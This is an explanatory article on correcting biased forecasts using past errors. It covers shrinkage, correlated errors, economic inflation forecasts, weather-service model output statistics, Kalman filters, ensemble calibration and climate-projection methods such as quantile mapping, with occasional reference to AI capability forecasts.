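# Correcting technology forecasts whose past errors ran in one direction

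## When can a forecaster's past errors be used to correct the next forecast?

Bias correction means adjusting a forecast to offset the errors in earlier forecasts of the same kind. If a weather model has run two degrees too warm for a month, a forecaster can subtract two degrees from tomorrow's figure. Weather services do this routinely, some governments add a percentage to the estimated cost of railways and roads, and economists have tried it on inflation forecasts for decades. The method is appealing when past errors mostly run in one direction, as they have in forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which rose faster than many forecasters expected. But it can also make a forecast worse, because the forecaster has only a limited number of past errors to learn from and the next error may not resemble them.

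The *signed error* of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, except for dates, where it is the forecast minus the outcome. A positive error therefore means that progress was greater or faster than the forecaster expected or, for cost forecasts, that the project cost more than expected. For example, a milestone forecast for 2030 that arrives in 2026 has an error of +4 years.

A forecaster's *bias* is the average signed error they would have over many comparable forecasts. The *spread* is the standard deviation of individual errors around that average. If a ministry's projects overrun by 20% on average, and about two thirds of them overrun by between 0% and 40%, the bias is 20% and the spread is about 20%. The average of past errors is only an estimate of the bias, and it may be a poor one when there are few errors.

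Using an estimate from past errors to correct the next forecast requires assuming *stationarity*, meaning that future errors will have the same bias and spread as those in the record. The quantity being forecast need not be stationary itself. AI capabilities could climb steeply for years, and if forecasters kept underestimating them by the same proportion, the proportional errors would be stationary. Errors in forecasts of a stable quantity can still be unstable if the forecasters keep changing their method.

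### Differences, ratios and log odds

A correction applies the error from one forecast to another, often of a very different size, so the scale used to measure the error matters. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome works well for quantities such as temperature, where a typical error is about as large on a hot day as on a cold one. It works badly for costs, because a $10 million overrun is small for a billion-dollar railway but enormous for a footbridge.

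For costs, and for anything that grows by multiplication, the ratio of outcome to forecast is usually steadier than the difference between them. Statisticians tend to use the logarithm of this ratio, because outcomes of twice the forecast and half the forecast then give errors of the same size with opposite signs. If past errors average 0.4 in natural logarithms, the forecaster should multiply the next forecast by about 1.5.

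Probabilities need a third scale, because adding five percentage points to a forecast of 97% would give 102%. Forecasters instead shift the *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A shift of 0.69 doubles the odds, which moves 50% to 67% but 97% only to 98.5%. A single yes-or-no outcome has no finite log odds, so this kind of bias can be detected only across a batch of questions with known answers. Benchmark scores close to their ceiling of 100% behave much like probabilities and often need the same kind of correction.

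Which method appears more accurate can depend on the choice of scale. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, point out that one economic model may predict the level of a series better while its rival predicts the changes better. It is therefore safest to choose the scale before comparing corrections.

### What a correction costs

Suppose that each error is a constant bias b plus a random part with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the random parts are independent, so that one gives no information about another. The forecaster has n past errors and wants the smallest expected squared error on the next forecast. (Squaring penalises large misses heavily and treats over- and underestimates alike, which will not suit every user.)

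If the forecaster leaves the forecast alone, its expected squared error is

b² + σ².

Full correction adds the average of the n past errors to the new forecast. That takes out the bias, but the average is itself a little off, with a variance of σ²/n, and the inaccuracy passes straight into the corrected forecast. The expected squared error becomes

σ² + σ²/n.

Correcting a forecast by the full average of past errors reduces the expected squared error only if the bias is larger in size than σ/√n, the standard error of that average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of past errors. With only one past error, correction doubles the random part of the expected squared error, so the bias must be larger than σ for correction to help.

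Clements and Hendry tested such corrections on forecasts of British wages and prices. They fitted a model to data up to 1979 and used it to forecast the following years, when the old relationships had broken down. Twelve quarters ahead, the model overshot earnings by about 9% on average, with a standard deviation of about 4%. Adding the latest error to each forecast cut the average error to about 3%, but it raised the standard deviation to 12% and increased the total squared error. Adding the average of the latest four errors instead left an average error of 4% and a standard deviation of 8%, which made the total squared error slightly lower than with no correction.

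Suppose a forecaster's errors, measured in natural logarithms, have a mean of b = 0.4 and a standard deviation of σ = 0.6, so that outcomes are typically about one and a half times the forecast. Without correction, the expected squared error of the next forecast is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Correcting by the full average of n = 8 past errors reduces it by 22%, to 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.405.

The forecaster can do a little better still by applying only part of the correction, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If the forecaster adds a fraction w of the average past error, the expected squared error is σ² + (1 − w)²b² + w²σ²/n, and the fraction that minimises it is

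w = b² / (b² + σ²/n).

In the example this comes to 0.16/0.205, or about 0.78, and the expected squared error falls to 0.395. The gain over full correction is tiny because the record is fairly informative, and shrinkage matters much more when the record is less so. Applying half the correction beats applying none whenever b² exceeds a third of σ²/n, and it beats full correction whenever b² is less than three times σ²/n. Half is therefore a fairly safe choice for a forecaster unsure how large the bias is, provided that the bias lasts.

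The formula requires the true bias, b. Using the observed average instead makes the correction too large, because chance inflates the square of an average. For sets of weather forecasts, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that the squared average of n errors has an expected value of b² + σ²/n. The usual remedy is to subtract the estimated σ²/n first. If the eight errors averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, this would lower the estimate of b² from 0.16 to 0.115 and the shrinkage factor from 0.78 to 0.72.

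A forecaster who corrects only when a statistical test shows bias will miss some useful corrections. By the rule above, correction helps once the true bias is larger than one standard error, but with eight observations the usual test requires an average error about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The same eight errors have an average 1.9 standard errors from zero, so they would fail the test. Goodwin and Lawton (2003), in *Debiasing forecasts*, examined the policy of testing first under conditions where the test's assumptions held, and concluded that always correcting is preferable in most practical contexts.

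### Errors that share a cause

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the past errors are independent. If eight forecasts of different benchmarks were made in the same spring, and all underestimated progress because of the same new training method, they provide far less evidence than eight independent errors would.

Keep the numbers as before, but let the random parts of the eight past errors have a correlation of 0.5 because one shock hit all of them. The variance of their average is no longer σ²/n. It is σ² divided by the *effective number of errors*,

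n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For n = 8 and ρ = 0.5 this is 8/4.5, or about 1.8. If the shock was a one-off and plays no part in the next forecast, full correction now gives an expected squared error of 0.56, worse than the 0.52 of the untouched forecast. Collecting more errors from the same episode would not rescue it. However large n grows, the effective number never passes 1/ρ, which is 2, and with two effective errors full correction still loses. A shrunken correction of about 0.44 does help, bringing the figure down to 0.45.

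Now suppose the shock persists and raises the ninth outcome by the same amount as it raised the first eight. The average past error then includes both the shock and the bias, so adding that average to the new forecast corrects for both. Expected squared error falls to 0.20.

| Eight past errors, b = 0.4, σ = 0.6 | No correction | Full correction | Best fraction to apply | Result at that fraction |
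|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Shared shock, now over | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Shared shock, still present | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The record of past errors can be identical in the last two rows. The rows differ in a fact about the next forecast, which cannot be calculated from the old errors. Full correction can help even if the shock persists only in part. With these numbers, it breaks even when the shock in the next forecast has a correlation of about 0.12 with the old one.

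Liu and Vasnev (2026) show in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* that the best amount to add to a forecast is the error one should expect given everything known when making it. Their opening illustration uses forecasts of passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. Averaging two forecasting methods lowered the mean squared error from 188, for the better of the two, to 150. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast lowered it further, to 103. The errors in those twelve months had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next, so a factor of one half was bound to do well, and the example is better as an illustration than as a test. Liu and Vasnev also find that in American economic surveys the benefit fades quickly as the last known error gets older. They stress that their theorem covers only the ideal correction, and that an estimated one may not help.

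### Why errors run in one direction

Runs of forecast errors in the same direction are fairly common. Zarnowitz (1983) reported in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* that American forecasters surveyed since 1968 strongly tended to underestimate inflation. Such a run can come from a fixed flaw in the method, a lasting change in the world that forecasters are slow to recognize, or chance. The value of a correction depends on the cause.

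Past errors are easiest to use for correction when they come from a fixed flaw that biases the forecasts. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that fewer flaws do this than one might think. In a stationary world, a model that omits relevant variables forecasts less precisely, but its errors still average zero because its constant term absorbs the average effect of the missing variables. Omitting the constant term itself biases the forecasts permanently. A thermometer that reads a degree low also produces a lasting bias, as does a costing manual with no line for legal disputes. Correction works on flaws like these, and it works better as the record of past errors grows.

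A lasting change is harder to handle. Castle and colleagues consider a forecaster who has the right equation until the long-run average of the quantity shifts. Every later forecast then misses by the size of the shift, in the same direction, until the forecaster revises the equation. If everything else in the equation changes but that average stays the same, the errors vary more widely but don't tend in one direction. Even a rational forecaster can make one-directional errors while learning about a change. *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* (1989) attributes about half of the underprediction of the dollar in the early 1980s to rational learning about a change in monetary policy.

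Correction can help here, but only between the shift and the moment when forecasters catch up, and after that it does harm. In the independent version of the example, forecasters who had caught up would have an expected squared error of 0.36, and still adding the old correction would raise it to about 0.57. Castle and colleagues liken corrections of this kind to insurance, with extra variance as the premium.

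A shift also makes it unclear how much of the record to use. Errors from before the shift are misleading, but discarding them leaves fewer to average. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, find that when forecasts are judged by squared error, it is better to ignore small shifts, for much the same reason that a small bias is not worth correcting.

Past errors can also fall on the same side by chance, in which case there is no bias to carry forward and a correction won't help. Eight unbiased errors all fall on the same side only once in 128 times if they are independent. But if they are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, this happens two times in nine.

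Standard tests can also find bias where there is none. Webb (1987), in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, simulated 1,000 random walks and used the latest value of each as its forecast, which is the best possible forecast for such a series. The usual regression test for bias, which is not valid for random walks, rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level in 189 of them.

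Webb describes another trap, which economists call the peso problem. The Mexican peso long traded in forward markets below its fixed exchange rate because traders expected an eventual devaluation. Until it came, their forecasts all erred in the same direction. Correcting for those errors would have removed a sensible allowance for a rare event.

### Testing a correction on forecasts it has not seen

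Since the errors alone rarely reveal their cause, the practical check is to try the correction *out-of-sample*, on forecasts that were not used to fit it. An *in-sample* test, on the same forecasts that supplied the estimate, can't show whether the correction will help the next forecast. Subtracting the average from any set of errors lowers their mean squared error by the square of that average, whether the average reflects bias or luck. In the example with eight independent errors, the expected squared error after correction would be 0.315 for the eight past forecasts and 0.405 for the next one.

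Webb tested whether past errors could be used to correct inflation forecasts from Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates, which looked clearly biased over 1970 to 1984. He estimated a correction from the first 25 forecasts and applied it to the next one, then added that quarter's result and estimated again, until he had 32 corrected forecasts. The corrected forecasts were slightly less accurate than the ones Wharton had published.

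Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, followed a similar procedure with inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, estimating the bias each quarter from the previous five or ten years. With five-year windows and the initial inflation figures as outcomes, adding the full estimated bias raised the typical error (the root mean squared error) by about 12%, while adding half of it lowered the error by a negligible 1% or so. Adding half did better than adding all of it in every variant he tried. Correcting only after a test detected bias also helped in most variants, though not always when he added half of a bias estimated over five years. Croushore's test was designed for biases that come and go, as the bias in these forecasts did, which may explain why his result seems to contradict Goodwin and Lawton's.

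An earlier version of the study, *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025), applied the method to forecasts of corporate profits as a share of the American economy. The full correction made the typical error more than 30% larger, and the half correction about 10% larger. Croushore attributes this to the bias changing over time, so that by the time there were five or ten years of errors to estimate it from, the forecasts no longer had that bias.

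## How do weather services correct their models?

Weather services have an easier job than economic forecasters because they make the same kinds of forecast every day and learn most outcomes within a week or so. They have corrected their models by formula since the late 1960s.

A numerical weather model uses physical equations to compute the future state of the atmosphere at points on a grid. Its raw output for a particular town is often poor. *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* (Kalnay, 2003) attributes this to biases in the models, terrain that only roughly matches the real terrain, and local influences that the models may miss. Models also don't directly forecast some of the things people want to know, such as the chance of a thunderstorm. In 1972 Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US National Weather Service published the standard account of *model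 output statistics* (MOS), a remedy that uses regression to relate observed weather to the model's forecasts.

### From archive to equation

Model output statistics (MOS) starts with an archive of the model's past forecasts. For each forecast, the service estimates the model's values at a weather station from the surrounding grid points and pairs them with what the station later observed. The candidate predictors include the model's temperature, humidity and wind at various heights, recent observations, and facts about the place and season.

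A procedure called screening regression then chooses among them. Dallavalle, in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, describes how it works. The computer first picks the predictor that accounts for the most variation in the observations. Next it picks whichever remaining predictor adds most to the first, and it continues until it reaches a set number of predictors or no candidate adds enough. The result is an equation of the form

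Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + … + aₖXₖ,

where the Xs are the chosen predictors and the coefficients minimise the squared error over the archive. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, the service codes the outcome as 1 or 0 and reads Y as a probability.

Each equation covers one lead time and one season. In the American system of the early 2000s, each station also had its own equations for temperature and wind (Dallavalle, Erickson and Maloney, *Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance for Short-Range Projections*). The developers generally required at least 200 cases per equation. For most other elements, including rain, they pooled stations from similar regions to get a larger sample. By 2012 the system had grown to 9 million equations and 75 million forecasts a day, maintained by about a dozen meteorologists (Antolik, 2012, *Model Output Statistics (MOS)*).

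### Why the correction depends on the forecast

Suppose the formula for correcting a station's afternoon temperature forecast is 3 + 0.8x, where x is the model's forecast in °C. A forecast of 10 °C becomes 11 °C, and a forecast of 25 °C becomes 23 °C. The formula raises forecasts below 15 °C and lowers those above it.

When the model forecasts x °C, the expected signed error is 3 − 0.2x, so its forecasts are predictably too low on cold days and too high on warm ones. If the forecasts average 15 °C over the season, these errors average to zero, and adding the average error to each forecast would change nothing.

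An equation like this can arise even when the model's physics has no flaw. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both average 15 °C, have the same variance v, and have a correlation of ρ. The slope that minimises squared error is then ρ, so a correlation of 0.8 gives exactly 3 + 0.8x. An unusually warm forecast is partly signal and partly error, so the best estimate is closer to the average. The correction lowers the expected squared error from 2v(1 − ρ) to v(1 − ρ²), which is a modest reduction from 0.40v to 0.36v when the correlation is 0.8, and a halving from 2v to v when it is zero.

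As the lead time grows and the model's skill fades, the slope shrinks and the corrected forecast approaches the seasonal average, so each lead time needs its own equation. Some of the accuracy that MOS gains at long lead times comes from this shift toward the average. The shift also tones down the model's forecasts of unusual weather, which makes the corrected forecasts less useful to people who care most about extremes.

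### Perfect prognosis

Before MOS, American forecasters used a method called *perfect prognosis*. Like MOS, it fits a regression, but it relates local weather to the observed state of the atmosphere at about the same time. The forecaster then puts the model's forecast into the equation as if it were a perfect observation. The method needs no archive of model forecasts, which was a great advantage in the 1960s, when models were changing quickly and nobody had saved a long run of their output.

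The weakness is that the equation contains no information about the model's errors. Glahn (2020), in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, describes an early test by William Klein, who championed the method. In 1948 Klein related winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper atmosphere. His equations put the rainfall in the right class about two thirds of the time when he used observed maps. When he used maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, the equations were right only about a quarter of the time and did worse than an official forecaster.

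MOS equations are fitted to a model's own forecasts, so their coefficients correct for both the model's average bias and its unreliability. But an equation fitted to one model's errors may not suit the next model, whereas a perfect-prognosis equation doesn't depend on any particular model.

### How much accuracy MOS adds

According to Dallavalle, in Glahn and Lowry's first tests, at a small number of stations, MOS forecasts of the day's maximum temperature were about as accurate as perfect prognosis forecasts and less accurate than the official ones. Some bias remained, and Glahn and Lowry suspected that changes to the model during the sample period had partly caused it.

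Operational results were more favourable. Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004), in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, followed forecasts for 80 American stations from 1966 to 2004. Maximum temperature forecasts clearly improved when MOS replaced perfect prognosis in August 1973, especially in the colder half of the year. For minimum temperature, an improvement appeared only in the warmer half. Because the study compared successive years, other changes may have contributed.

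The gain over raw model output can be much larger. Kalnay reports one-day temperature forecasts for eight American stations in July and August 1997, in which MOS cut the model's typical error by 57%, from 5.36 °C to 2.29 °C. Dallavalle and colleagues compared temperature forecasts at 300 stations in the winter of 2002–03. They found that MOS forecasts were much more accurate than the raw output of the newer of two models, even when the MOS forecasts were based on the older model.

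A regression needs a long record. In *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?*, Neilley and Hanson fitted regression equations for 80 American cities to only the first 100 days of 2003 and tested them on roughly the next 50. They compared the results with those from simply removing the model's average error.

| Typical error in Neilley and Hanson's test | Raw model | Average error removed | Regression |
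|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, days 1–8 (°C) | 2.96 | 2.76 | 3.13 |
| Temperature, day 2 (°C) | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.28 |
| Wind speed, days 1–8 (m/s) | 2.14 | 2.24 | 1.93 |

Over all eight days, the regression made temperature forecasts worse than no correction at all, while the simple correction improved them. The reverse was true for wind speed. The test was hard for the regression because its equations came mostly from winter weather but were applied in spring. Neilley and Hanson also left out the seasonal averages that the National Weather Service uses as predictors, and they say including them would have improved the regression's results considerably.

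Kalnay credits the improvement in weather forecasts over the decades mostly to better models and better use of observations to start them from, rather than to correction. Improving a model conflicts with correcting its output, because model output statistics (MOS) works best when the model stays the same.

### When the model changes

According to Kalnay, MOS performs best when the archive covers several years, the model changes as little as possible during that time, and the service keeps using the same model afterwards. These conditions are practical requirements of the stationarity assumption, and every model upgrade violates them.

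The US service faced this problem in spring 2001, a year after it had introduced new MOS equations. Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll (2002), in *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, ran the existing equations on output from an upgraded global model before the service adopted it. In March the temperature forecasts were about 2 °F colder than those based on the old version, and less accurate. The modellers found that an error in the treatment of snow had partly caused this, and fixed it. A cold bias remained, but the service adopted the new version because it gave fewer false alarms of tropical storms.

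Erickson and colleagues then tested which past data would have produced the best equations for the new version. Equations based only on data from 1999 and 2000, when the model was fairly uniform, had the largest errors. Adding data from 1997 and 1998 helped significantly, even though the model had changed in between. The original equations, which used data from 1992 to 1999, were slightly better still. The test covered only one month, but it suggests that a short record from a uniform model has little advantage if the next version of the model is different.

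They also tried a quick repair. Each day they measured the error in the model's latest one-day temperature forecast and subtracted it from the temperatures going into refitted equations. This removed about 1.5 °F of the cold bias at most lead times, and the forecasts stayed accurate through August. One day's error is normally too noisy for this, but the repair worked here because the shift was large and consistent. The benefit faded at longer lead times.

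### Updateable MOS

Canada's weather service designed its correction equations, called *updateable MOS*, to adapt to model upgrades. It refits them about once a week, using a weighted mixture of data from the old and new versions of the model. For temperature, it starts using data from the new version once there are 30 cases. As more arrive, it gives the old data less weight, and it stops using them at 300.

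Before the service upgraded its regional model in September 2001, it ran the new version alongside the old one for six weeks. The first correction equations therefore combined about 35 cases from the new version with several hundred from the old one. Over the next three weeks, the raw temperature forecasts were too cold and the corrected ones were slightly too warm. Some overcorrection is expected when most of the data come from an older version with larger biases.

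### Kalman filtering

A *Kalman filter* revises the correction after every outcome, with no need to refit on a large archive. In its simplest form it tracks one number, the current estimate of the bias, b. When a new signed error e arrives, the estimate becomes

b + K(e − b),

where K, the *gain*, is a number between 0 and 1. With a gain of 1, the forecaster adds the whole of the latest error, as Clements and Hendry did in one of their tests on wages and prices. A gain near 0 means that the estimate hardly moves.

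The best gain depends on how quickly the bias drifts. If r is the variance of the random part of a single error and q is the variance of the day-to-day change in the bias, the gain settles at the value K for which K²/(1 − K) = q/r. For example, if q is a twentieth of r, the gain is 0.2.

If an upgrade makes the model 2 °C colder, a filter with a gain of 0.2 corrects on average for 0.4 °C of the shift after one outcome, 1.3 °C after five and 1.8 °C after ten. A higher gain would correct the shift sooner, but it would also pass more of each day's noise into the next forecast.

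Kalnay applies the same idea to the coefficients of a regression. In the 1997 comparison, a Kalman filter with the model's temperature as its only predictor reduced the typical error from 5.36 °C to 3.07 °C after a few days of adjustment. MOS reduced it to 2.29 °C, but used more than ten predictors and several years of data. Even so, 12 of the 20 countries whose corrections Gneiting (2014) lists in *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* used Kalman filters.

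### Reforecasts

A service can also create the missing archive. It runs the current model on past dates, starting each run from the conditions recorded at the time, and compares these *reforecasts* with what happened. A new model can then have decades of errors on the day it enters service. (Researchers can rerun an AI forecasting system on old questions in a similar way, if its training data don't include the answers.)

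Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006) describe one such archive in *Reforecasts*. They ran a 1998 version of the American global model 15 times, from slightly different starting conditions, for every day since 1979. ESRL/PSD, the research group behind the project, reports in *Reforecast Products* that corrected forecasts from this old model beat uncorrected forecasts from newer versions. This shows the value of a long record, though a corrected newer model might have done better than either.

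Long records matter most for rare events. As *Addressing model uncertainty through statistical post-processing using reforecasts* points out, last week's error on a forecast of 1 mm of rain is unlikely to help correct today's forecast of 50 mm. The forecaster needs other forecasts of about 50 mm, and a few months of data may contain none. However, Hamill and colleagues note that reforecasts compete with daily forecasts for computing time, and that weather centres usually prefer to run the daily model in as much detail as they can. Decades of reforecasts help only if the climate has stayed reasonably stable.

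### Correcting the spread

Modern services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The set of runs is called an *ensemble*. Its spread is usually too small, so it needs correcting as well as the average.

*Ensemble MOS* makes both at once. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replace the ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are

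mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ and variance = c + dS².

Here the Xs are the forecasts of the m ensemble members and S² is their variance. The coefficient d is large when the members' disagreement is a good guide to the size of the error, and falls to about zero when it is no guide, which leaves the uncertainty constant at c. The fitted coefficients minimise a score that penalises a forecast distribution for being far from the outcome and for being needlessly wide.

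Ensemble MOS was tested on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, from a five-member ensemble. If the outcome behaved like a sixth member, it would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it would fall between the lowest and highest forecasts two thirds of the time. For temperature, it did so only 29% of the time. Correcting each member's bias reduced the typical error of the ensemble average from 3.18 °C to 2.95 °C, but the range still contained the outcome only 31% of the time. Ensemble MOS lowered the typical error slightly further, to 2.91 °C, and its intervals, which were meant to contain two thirds of outcomes, contained 69% and were about twice as wide as the original range.

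For air pressure, correcting only the bias made the uncertainty estimates worse. The correction pulled the ensemble members closer together, so the share of outcomes inside their range fell from 54% to 41%. With ensemble MOS, the share was 66%. A forecaster who removes a bias can therefore still be badly overconfident, and may even be more overconfident than before.

Gneiting and colleagues refitted the equations each day to data from the most recent 40 days. For pressure, accuracy improved quickly as they lengthened this window to 30 days, changed little up to 45, and then slowly declined, probably because the biases vary with the season. They chose the 40-day window using the same 39 days on which they report their results, which makes the method look more accurate than it is, though probably not by much, since any window from 30 to 45 days gave similar accuracy.

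Later work applied the method to the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Gneiting's review reports that a corrected temperature forecast was as good as an uncorrected one made for a date two to four days nearer.

Machine learning extends these methods. NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists neural networks among the alternatives to linear regression. A network can fit patterns that nobody specified in advance, such as a warm bias that appears only on calm, clear nights. But it also depends on a stable record, because its coefficients stay fixed until someone retrains it. It has more coefficients to estimate than a linear equation, for which 100 days of data were already too few in Neilley and Hanson's test.

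### How far AI capability forecasts are from this

A daily forecast for one station produces about 180 cases in each warm or cold season, so an equation for either season reaches 200 cases a few weeks into the second such season. Someone who forecasts ten AI benchmarks once a year would need 20 years. But the ten errors from each year would share causes. If their correlation were 0.5, they would count as only about 1.8 independent errors, and collecting the equivalent of 200 would take 110 years.

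The method of forecasting AI doesn't stay the same for that long either. A weather service can freeze a model or rerun it on past data. People who forecast AI change their reasoning after reading about their own errors, and nobody can rerun their judgement as it would have been in 2019. The subject changes too, because a new training method can alter how quickly AI improves, whereas the physics of the atmosphere stays the same from year to year.

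Feedback is also slow. The Kalman filter in the example needed ten outcomes to absorb about 90% of a sudden shift in bias. That takes ten days for a daily temperature forecast but ten years for an annual forecast. Raising the gain to 0.5 would shorten this to about four years, but half of each year's random error would carry over into the next forecast.

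## Does a correction survive when the climate itself changes?

A weather service soon notices when a correction stops working, because it can compare its forecasts with new outcomes every day. Climate scientists projecting the 2080s can't make that check, because they estimate a model's bias over recent decades and apply the correction to conditions nobody has observed. Keith Dixon of NOAA describes projections for 2086–2095 that use equations fitted to 1979–2008. Their central assumption is stationarity, meaning that the fitted relationships will still hold in the later period.

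Researchers routinely assume that corrections estimated from past data will still hold as the climate changes. *Climate2Energy* (2025), a method for including climate change in energy planning, estimates biases over 1995–2015 and applies the corrections to 2080–2100. *Assessing the impact of climate change and rising temperatures on life insurance* (2026) uses data from 2000 to 2014 to correct projections up to 2100.

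Climate models also differ from weather models in that their simulated days don't correspond to real ones. A model's 14 July 1995 is a plausible July day in the climate of the 1990s, not a forecast for that date. Scientists therefore can't pair each simulated day with an observed one, as model output statistics (MOS) pairs forecasts with outcomes. They instead compare averages or whole distributions over 15 to 30 years. This gives a reasonable estimate of a location's bias but little information about how that bias changes as the climate warms.

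### From delta change to quantile mapping

Suppose summer days at a station averaged 24 °C in the past, while a model gives 26 °C for the past and 29 °C for the future. The *delta change* method adds the model's simulated warming, 3 °C, to the observed record and gets 27 °C. *Linear scaling* subtracts the model's past bias, 2 °C, from its future values and also gets 27 °C. The averages agree because both methods take the simulated warming as correct. But delta change keeps the observed pattern of hot and cool days, while linear scaling keeps the model's pattern. For rainfall, both methods usually use ratios instead of differences.

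*Variance scaling* also stretches or shrinks the model's departures from its average, so that they vary as much as the observed ones. *Quantile mapping* goes further and corrects the whole distribution. It finds where a simulated value ranks among the model's past values, and replaces it with the observed value of the same rank. In symbols, the corrected value of x is

G⁻¹(F(x)),

where F(x) is the share of the model's past values at or below x, and G⁻¹ gives the observed value with that same share at or below it.

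In this example, five days represent a whole summer, ordered from coolest to hottest. The model has the right past average but too little variation, and it projects 3 °C of warming for every day.

| Temperature (°C) | Model, past | Observed, past | Model, future | Quantile mapping | Quantile delta mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolest day | 20 | 18 | 23 | 22.5 | 21 |
| Second | 22 | 21 | 25 | 25.5 | 24 |
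| Third | 24 | 24 | 27 | 28.5 | 27 |
| Fourth | 26 | 27 | 29 | 31.5 (extrapolated) | 30 |
| Hottest day | 28 | 30 | 31 | 34.5 (extrapolated) | 33 |
| Average | 24 | 24 | 27 | 28.5 | 27 |

The future value of 23 °C lies halfway between two of the model's past values, 22 and 24, so quantile mapping corrects it to 22.5 °C, halfway between the matching observations, 21 and 24. But 29 and 31 °C are hotter than anything in the model's past, so the mapping has no entry for them. The table extends the line through the last two points. Another common choice is to keep the correction for the hottest past day, +2 °C, which gives 31 and 33 °C, and a third is to cap both days at the observed maximum of 30 °C. The average warming under these three methods is 4.5 °C, 4.1 °C and 3.3 °C respectively, and the past data can't show which is right.

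Quantile mapping distorts the warming even without extrapolation. It warms the coolest future day by 4.5 °C instead of 3 °C, although that day is within the historical range. The observed temperatures are 1.5 times as spread out as the model's, so the mapping multiplies every temperature difference in the model by 1.5, including the difference between past and future.

### Preserving the projected trend

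*Quantile delta mapping* avoids this by correcting the past distribution and then adding the model's projected change at each rank. *Bias correction of GCM precipitation by quantile mapping* (Cannon, Sobie and Murdock, 2015) gives an example for rainfall, where the method multiplies by the relative change instead of adding. The model's 99th percentile rises from 28.5 in the past to 36.5 in the middle of this century, an increase of 28%. Applying that increase to the observed 99th percentile, 22.6, gives a corrected projection of 28.9.

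The choice of correction method can greatly affect projections of extremes. Cannon and colleagues corrected three global models' rainfall projections for Canada under a high-emissions scenario, and estimated the daily rainfall that would be exceeded about once in 20 years. The uncorrected models projected that this amount would increase by at most 120% by the 2080s. After quantile mapping, the increase exceeded 500% in some places, while the maximum after quantile delta mapping was about 140%.

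A test on historical data did not reveal this. Cannon and colleagues fitted the methods to data from 1971–2000 and tested them on 1950–1970 and 2001–2005. Quantile mapping and quantile delta mapping did equally well, because rainfall had changed too little for the difference in how they treat trends to matter.

A correction should preserve the model's trend only if that trend is right. In the temperature example, if the model's temperatures vary too little because it responds too weakly to anything that heats the ground, it probably understates greenhouse warming too, and 4.5 °C might be closer to the truth than 3 °C. But if they vary too little because the model misses some kinds of weather, there is no reason to increase the warming.

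Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017), in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*, are sceptical that quantile mapping improves trends. The method is fitted mainly to day-to-day variation as different air masses pass over a place. A temperature of 25 °C might occur on a rare sunny day now and on an overcast, rainy day in a warmer climate, and the model's error may differ between the two. *Scaled distribution mapping* also finds that the correction for a given value doesn't stay constant, and proposes another trend-preserving method.

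There is also evidence that some projected trends are wrong. *New confidence in regional temperature projections despite model deficiencies*, by Christensen and Boberg, reports that many models have warm biases that grow in hot, dry conditions, and concludes that these models probably exaggerate future warming in such regions. A correction that preserves the projected trend would keep the exaggeration.

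### Testing on the warmest and wettest years

The historical record contains some unusually warm months, which can stand in for a warmer climate. In *On the need for bias correction of regional climate change projections*, Christensen, Boberg and colleagues (2008) fed reconstructions of past weather into 13 regional models, which simulate one area in detail, so that the simulated months corresponded to real ones. Each model's bias varied systematically with the observed temperature or rainfall. The researchers then set aside the warmest quarter of months, fitted a quadratic curve to the rest, and found that they could use the curve to estimate the months they had left out. The same method worked for the wettest quarter.

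This is evidence for a flexible correction over a constant one. Christensen and colleagues warn that assuming a constant bias can have significant limitations once the warmest months are more than 4–6 °C hotter than today's. But a quadratic correction can be badly wrong far outside the data it was fitted to, so its success on the warmest past months is only weak evidence that it would work for months several degrees hotter.

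In *Is bias correction of regional climate model (RCM) simulations possible*, Teutschbein and Seibert (2013) compared several correction methods in five Swedish river catchments, using 15 regional models. They sorted the years 1961–2000 by temperature, fitted each correction to the 20 coldest years and tested it on the 20 warmest, then did the reverse. They did the same with dry and wet years. The cold and warm years differed by 0.9–1.7 °C in temperature, and the dry and wet years differed by 6–30% in rainfall.

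Overall, uncorrected output had the largest errors and quantile mapping the smallest. Delta change matches the calibration years perfectly by construction, but its errors grew most in the test years. The overall ranking overstates the benefit of the corrections because it includes the years used to fit them. When the corrections were fitted to dry years and tested on seasonal rainfall in wet years, quantile mapping beat the uncorrected output in 14 of 20 combinations of season and catchment, and linear scaling in 12. Most of quantile mapping's failures were in autumn, when the uncorrected simulations were already fairly accurate.

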